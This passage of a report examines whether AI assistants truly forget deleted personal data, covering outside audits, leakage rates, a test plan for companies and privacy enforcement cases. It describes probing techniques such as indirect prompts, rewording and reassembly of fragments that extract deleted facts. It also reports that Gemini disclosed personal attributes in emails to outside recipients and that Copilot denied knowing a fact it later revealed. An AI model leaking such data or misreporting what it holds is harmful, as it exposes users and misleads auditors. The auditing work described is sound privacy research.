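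The diary comparison also fails once an agent acts on the notes. In a proof of concept, *FORGETMENOT* (2026) had Gemini send emails to outside recipients. Gemini included 71% of the tested attributes in at least one email, although the conversations hadn't supplied them. These included relatives' names and a mother's maiden name, a common answer to security questions.

A provider could give both views some weight by treating its own uses of the information differently from Ana's. Her messages can stay in her chat history, where she can find them. The provider has much less reason to extract a named relative's illness into a lasting record, infer more from it or let an agent pass it on. It also should not combine mentions of Rui from different users' accounts to make his requests easier to answer, because that would create the file on him that Garimella warns about.

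## Checking that access and deletion worked

Ana's deletion receipt shows what the company's software recorded, and the software could be wrong. Asking the assistant what it remembers isn't a reliable check either, because it could guess correctly. A better test is to ask about facts the assistant could know only from its memory, then ask the same questions from a second account without those facts to see how often it guesses right.

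### How to test a memory from outside

A tester opens an account for an invented person and mentions some unusual facts in ordinary conversation, such as a tortoise named Bramwell and an allergy to star anise. The tester then starts a new chat to check that the assistant remembers these facts, because deletion can't be tested on facts the system never saved. Next, the tester requests access and checks that the reply includes these facts and everything else an access reply must contain.

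After that, the tester deletes everything, waits, and asks about the facts in several ways. The tester also asks the same questions in a second account, where the conversations were the same but left out those facts.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) used this paired design on small open models. They gave each agent an invented code, copied its records into a summary and deleted the original record. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the code in response to one direct question in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with different names and wording. Agents that had never been given the code got it right in none of the 400 cases.

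The researchers deliberately left the summary in place, so these figures measure how readily a model reveals a leftover copy, not how often real products leave one. Recovery fell to zero when they also removed or rebuilt every summary made from the deleted record, as the lineage procedure does.

Two of their other experiments show how a tester can miss a leak. In one, they split each code into three parts and stored them in separate records. No complete copy existed, but three models reassembled the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, the models never produced the whole code but usually revealed the other two parts, so a tester should count partial answers as leaks.

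In the other experiment, an automatic scorer reported no leaks from two models, although their raw answers contained the code in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. The models had answered in the format the researchers requested, but the scorer checked for a different one.

A model can also infer a deleted fact from clues elsewhere in the user's history. *MemCut* (2026) tested 456 invented secrets that left such clues. After the message that disclosed a secret and ten further messages were deleted, a model could still work out 39% to 76% of the secrets.

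The strictest test compares the memory after deletion with one rebuilt without the conversation. Ramesh (2026) tried this in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* on an experimental memory that stores a model's internal calculations instead of sentences. Deletion worked better than telling the model to forget, but an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the record.

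### The FORGETMENOT audit

*FORGETMENOT* tested five commercial assistants from the outside: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot and Replika, a companion chatbot. The researchers invented two people, each with 83 attributes, from blood type to bankruptcy. They collected about 3,800 sessions from free accounts in June and July 2026.

Some accounts received the facts in ordinary conversation, with no request to remember them. Others received pasted text that contained words such as "remember", which generally made the assistants save more. Pasting an email into a chat can therefore make an assistant save things the user never meant it to keep.

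The researchers tested each assistant with all its memory intact, with the chats deleted but the saved memory kept, and with everything deleted. They read the memory page, asked the assistant what it remembered in general, and then asked about each attribute by name. They also used indirect prompts, such as a task that required the fact or an urgent request to complete a sentence.

#### What the memory page left out

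On average, specific questions recovered 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory page showed. The table gives the share of the 83 attributes that each method found after ordinary conversations, with the chats deleted and the saved memory left in place.

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions | Gap between page and specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
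| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 31.3 points |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 30.1 points |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 34.9 points |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | none |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 9.6 points |

Results varied widely around the average. Claude's page showed as many attributes as specific questions recovered, while Gemini's and Copilot's pages showed none. A general question to Claude recovered only 6% of the attributes, so a user who relied on that answer would have missed most of what the page listed.

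Hidden memory records may not account for the whole gap, because the assistants could also have answered from deleted chats if some were still searchable. In either case, the page didn't show everything the assistant could use. The audit included no formal access requests, so it doesn't show what the companies would have sent in reply.

#### What remained after deletion

The researchers measured leakage as the share of answers that revealed the fact they had asked about. The second column below averages the results across both ways of planting facts and across direct and indirect questions. The last two columns cover only specific questions after ordinary conversations. "Before" means the chats were gone but the saved memory remained.

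| Assistant | Mean leakage after full deletion | Specific questions, before | Specific questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 15.4% | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 10.4% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 3.7% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 2.1% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Replika's "before" figure is a calculation from the published average for all five assistants.

An assistant that saved little to begin with can look good on the mean alone, so the change in leakage matters as much as the final rate. Deleting the saved memory cut Claude's leakage on specific questions by 94% and ChatGPT's by about a quarter, but hardly changed Copilot's. In the accounts with pasted text, however, Copilot's leakage fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. This difference suggests that one deletion had failed or was still in progress.

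Some of the surviving facts were sensitive. ChatGPT still revealed that one invented user had ulcerative colitis, and Replika often revealed details about mental health.

Copilot's answers also depended on how a question was worded. Before the full deletion, its reply to a direct question denied any knowledge of a user's date of birth, but its reply to a later indirect prompt revealed it. By contrast, 3,081 of the 3,088 recoveries in Saleh and colleagues' tests came from the first question. Their model received its whole memory in the prompt, whereas a commercial assistant usually has to search for the right record, so rewording the question can retrieve a different record.

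Rewording a prompt can also bring out facts a model seemed to have unlearned, according to *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026).

#### Facts in emails to other people

The audit also included the email test in which Gemini disclosed 71% of the attributes at least once. Across all attempts, the leakage rate was 31.9%.

The researchers used prompts intended to trigger disclosure, so the rate for ordinary emails is probably lower. They tested only Gemini because the other assistants didn't complete such tasks on their own.

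### How much the audit proves

The researchers waited only 48 hours after deletion before testing for leakage. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's help pages indicate a memory summary can remain for 30 days after the user deletes the chat behind it. Some of ChatGPT's leakage might therefore have disappeared within a month. Testing the same accounts again on day 31 would have helped to distinguish slow deletions from failed ones.

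The deletions also differed between assistants. Gemini's option to delete all memories was unavailable, so the researchers could delete only the chats there. ChatGPT's redesigned memory was still rolling out that summer, so the results from free accounts may not apply to it.

To limit lucky guesses, the researchers chose rare but plausible values and used an older language model to check that the values were hard to predict. This works well for an unusual name or a card number, but less well for gender or relationship status. *FORGETMENOT* had no comparison accounts that had never held the facts, so nobody can subtract the lucky guesses from the results, though guessing is unlikely to explain a value as specific as ulcerative colitis.

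GPT-4.1 graded the answers and matched human labels in 99% of a 500-answer sample. Grading errors of about 1% could account for all of Claude's 0.6%, but not for ChatGPT's 26.7%.

The audit used only two invented people, so one failed deletion could affect dozens of answers. It is good evidence that the assistants could sometimes still access deleted facts two days later, but much weaker evidence for the exact percentages or for a ranking of the five products. Stronger attacks might have recovered more facts.

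*FORGETMENOT* includes no replies from the companies, and none appears to have responded publicly. They could clarify whether the facts appeared because deletion was delayed, because the chats were searchable, or because the deletion controls don't remove every copy.

### Whether a leak proves a breach of the law

The audit's findings matter legally as evidence of how the same systems may treat real users, but the leaks don't prove that the companies broke the GDPR or the CCPA. Two days is well within both laws' deadlines, although the GDPR also prohibits undue delay. The people in the audit were also invented, so they had no rights for the companies to violate.

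If Ana's assistant mentioned a diagnosis three months after she asked the company to delete it, her case would be much stronger. The company might have a legal reason to keep a copy, such as a lawsuit, but that would hardly justify letting the assistant use it in conversation. Under the GDPR, the company must also be able to show that it complied.

A test in which the assistant reveals no personal data doesn't prove compliance either, because the company may still hold transcripts in logs the assistant can't search.

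### A test plan for a company

A company can run a better test than an outsider because it can open many accounts and inspect its own data stores. This plan uses 140 accounts: 60 in which a fact is planted and later deleted, 60 that never contain it, and 20 that keep it.

1. **Plant the facts.** Give each of the 60 accounts one target fact, drawn at random from a long list of unusual possibilities. Include stated facts, details about relatives and questions that might lead to a false inference. Give each comparison account the same conversations without the fact.
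2. **Confirm that the system saved them.** Wait for background processes to finish, then check that the assistant recalls each fact. Replace any it didn't save.
3. **Request access.** Use the public form, and don't tell the staff who answer that it is a test.
4. **Delete everything in the 60 accounts.** Then search the records, summaries, vectors, caches and logs directly. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) measured leaks from original records and summaries separately, which helps to locate a failure.
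5. **Ask again.** Test after 48 hours, after 30 days and after restoring a backup. Use direct questions, general questions, tasks, unfinished sentences and emails to a test inbox.
6. **Stop the test from contaminating itself.** Return each account to the same saved state before every question, because an answer that reveals a fact can put it back into memory. When Saleh and colleagues let Qwen save codes it had recovered, the number it could repeat in a new session rose from 64 to 76 out of 76.
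7. **Score the raw answers.** Search them for the facts, and have a person read possible paraphrases and partial matches.

Neither law sets a pass mark, so the following are suggestions.

| Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Access replies | every target fact and every inference the system stored, in all 60 replies |
| Company's stores after deletion | no target fact, except in a log or backup that the company can justify keeping |
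| Answers after deletion | 0 of 60 facts, whole or in part, on each test date |
| Emails after deletion | no target fact |
| Restored backup | no target fact returns to the live system |
| Comparison accounts | no correct answers; if there are any, replace those facts with less guessable ones |
| Accounts that keep their memory | the assistant recalls at least 18 of 20 facts |

The last check is whether the assistant can still recall facts that weren't deleted. If it can't, the questions are too weak or the memory is broken, and its failure to mention the deleted facts is weak evidence that they are gone.

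#### What 0 out of 60 means

Even if none of the 60 facts reappears, a test of this size could have missed rare deletion failures. If deletion fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 independent tests is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%.

The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of tests, gives almost the same answer with less work. 3/60 is 5%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 5%. If it handles 10,000 deletions a month, that could still mean up to 500 failures. To lower the limit to 1%, it would need about 300 tests without a failure.

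The calculation works only if the tests are independent, which is why the plan puts one target fact in each account. If the company had put ten facts in each of six accounts, and each deletion removed either all ten or none, it would have run only six independent tests. No failures in six tests would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

### What Europe's erasure review found

European regulators have also examined deletion, mainly by asking organisations about their procedures. The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) describes a coordinated review by 32 data protection authorities in 2025. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, while the other 23 began by gathering facts.

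The review covered 764 controllers and found seven recurring problems:

- missing or outdated procedures for handling requests;
- too little staff training;
- poor information for the people making requests;
- misuse of the exceptions that allow a refusal;
- unclear retention periods;
- uncertainty about deleting data from backups;
- weak anonymisation in place of deletion.

Several of these problems would cause trouble in an AI memory. Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups, and some controllers excluded them from deletion without giving a reason. Other controllers let people delete a profile or an app but kept the underlying data. Some that said they anonymised data had only masked part of it or replaced names with codes.

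The EDPB advises controllers to verify that they have erased the data and to be able to demonstrate it. It also mentions controllers that test their staff with fake requests, a method also included in the plan above. These recommendations aren't binding.

Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", but the sample may make organisations in general look more compliant than they are. The authorities had contacted 7,943 controllers, and many were free not to answer. Most of those that answered were public bodies, and most respondents had received no deletion requests in the previous two years. Controllers also can't report copies they don't know they have.

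The review also lists earlier penalties, some of them small. The Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests. Finland's authority fined a parking enforcement company €75,000 for several failings, including keeping data for too long. A court reduced that fine to €70,000.

### The Xandr fine

On 2 October 2026, Norway's data protection authority imposed a much larger fine of €8.6 million on the advertising technology company Xandr. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*, the company had processed data about people who used Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. The fine concerned only the lack of a legal basis and of a valid exception for special category data, and did not involve requests for access, correction or deletion.

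The decision is still relevant to a company that fills an AI memory with data from other apps. Xandr had relied on consent that Grindr collected, and the Norwegian authority found that consent invalid. It held that joint controllers must each check that the consent is valid and covers their own processing. The data was special category data because using Grindr revealed something about a person's sexual orientation.

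Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, reports that the fine in the decision is €8.5 million, slightly less than the amount announced, and that Xandr deleted records during the investigation. An AI company under investigation should check whether it needs to preserve records before its normal deletion schedule removes them.

### California's cases on mishandled requests

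In California, most recent cases concern opt-outs, which are requests that a business stop selling or sharing personal information. In September 2025, a nationwide retailer agreed to pay $1.35 million, partly for not carrying out such requests, as LexBlog reported. An entertainment company paid $2.75 million in February 2026 because its opt-outs didn't cover all devices and services linked to a customer's account, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *California AG Announces Largest CCPA Enforcement Settlement to Date*. In March, PlayOn Sports agreed to pay $1.10 million for not offering an effective opt-out, according to White & Case's *California Privacy Protection Agency issues $1.10 million fine*.

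Other cases involved excessive identity checks. InfoLawGroup's *California Privacy Enforcement* reports that the clothing company Todd Snyder required a selfie with a government ID from people who wanted to opt out. Honda demanded eight pieces of information for every type of request. A business can't demand proof of identity for an opt-out or for a request to limit the use of sensitive information. Paul, Weiss' *California Privacy Updates Q1 2026* adds that regulators have objected even to requiring an email confirmation before an opt-out.

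A company can be fined even when only a few people have made requests. In August 2026, California's privacy agency fined a data broker that had demanded part of people's Social Security numbers before letting them opt out. The broker had to pay $79,890 under the CCPA and $30,600 under the Delete Act, the state's law on data brokers (Orrick, 2026). The agency's director said "a mere handful" of consumers had asked to opt out (CalPrivacy, 2026).

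### Maximum penalties

A company that violates people's rights under the GDPR can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The 4% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €80 million.

The CCPA limits the fine for each violation but not the total. Since January 2025, the limit has been $2,663, or $7,988 if the violation is intentional or involves someone the business knows is under 16. The data broker's $79,890 is exactly 30 times the lower amount. A business that mishandled 1,000 deletion requests could be fined $2.66 million if each counted as one unintentional violation. The inflation adjustment due in January 2027 applies to these amounts too.

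None of these cases concerns AI memory. No regulator in the EU or California appears to have published a decision on how a company answered a request to see, correct or delete facts stored in AI memory. Companies therefore don't yet know how a regulator would treat a fact that resurfaces after deletion, or how much testing it would expect beforehand.
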